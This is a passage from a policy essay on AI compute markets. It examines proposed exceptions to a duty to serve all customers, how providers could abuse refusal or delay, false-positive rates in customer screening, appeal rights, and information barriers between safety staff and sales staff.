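A regulator can loosen an equal-treatment rule that turns out badly, but it cannot easily reunite a company it has split up or repay investors' losses under a price cap. That is a reason to try equal treatment and easier switching first, though neither would have gotten a start-up many machines during the shortage of spring 2026.

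### Refusing dangerous customers

A duty to serve everyone would also protect fraudsters and hostile states, so serious proposals include exceptions. Ramzanali and Rajan would let a provider refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on government sanctions, export-control or security lists. The provider could also refuse service in order to comply with the law, respond to security incidents, or stop malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. It would have to publish its policies on refusing service.

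The exception for malicious activity is the easiest to abuse, because the draft does not require evidence or a proportionate response. A provider could classify training a competing model on its output as malicious, although that is more a commercial threat than a public danger. It could also apply a genuine safety rule only to competitors. Delay is harder to challenge than refusal, since a provider can keep asking for more documents without ever refusing access. AT&T's internal proposals for "buying time" show how useful delay can be.

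Checks made in good faith also produce many mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 companies apply for access and 10 of them are dangerous. A check that catches 90% of dangerous applicants and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will refuse 9 dangerous companies and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten refusals will be mistakes. Wrongly refused companies need a quick appeal, and a provider that refuses many competitors can always blame unavoidable errors.

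A provider that cuts off a customer should have to give a written reason that an independent reviewer can test. It should apply the same check to its own products and to firms in which it has invested. Whether the customer keeps access during an appeal should depend on the danger. In a dispute over unpaid bills or broken terms of service, the customer should keep access, because losing it for a month could ruin a small company. If the provider suspects work on a biological weapon, it should be able to suspend access at once, since a few answers might be enough to do harm.

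Customer checks create a commercial risk because a compute owner that learns who its customers are and what they do also collects information useful to its product teams, such as a competitor's largest clients and growth. Order 889 kept a utility's power traders from seeing more about the grid than their rivals could, and a similar barrier could separate safety staff from sales and product staff. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid providers from using customers' confidential information to compete with them.

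Checks also work differently at each layer. A company that rents out accelerators knows who its tenant is but usually cannot see what the tenant's model generates without inspecting private data. A company that hosts a model can see the requests. A sensible division would have the compute owner verify identity and ultimate ownership, as is already expected under the American rule on remote access, and have the host monitor use. An owner that cut off a host because of what the host's customers had written would then need to show that the host had ignored warnings.

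Letting governments define the exceptions gives private companies less discretion and officials more. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, a company on a federal security list would lose its protection against refusal, even if officials had listed it by mistake. A provider could still choose to serve it, but few would take the risk. The company would need a right to challenge the listing in court, because every large provider would probably consult the same list.
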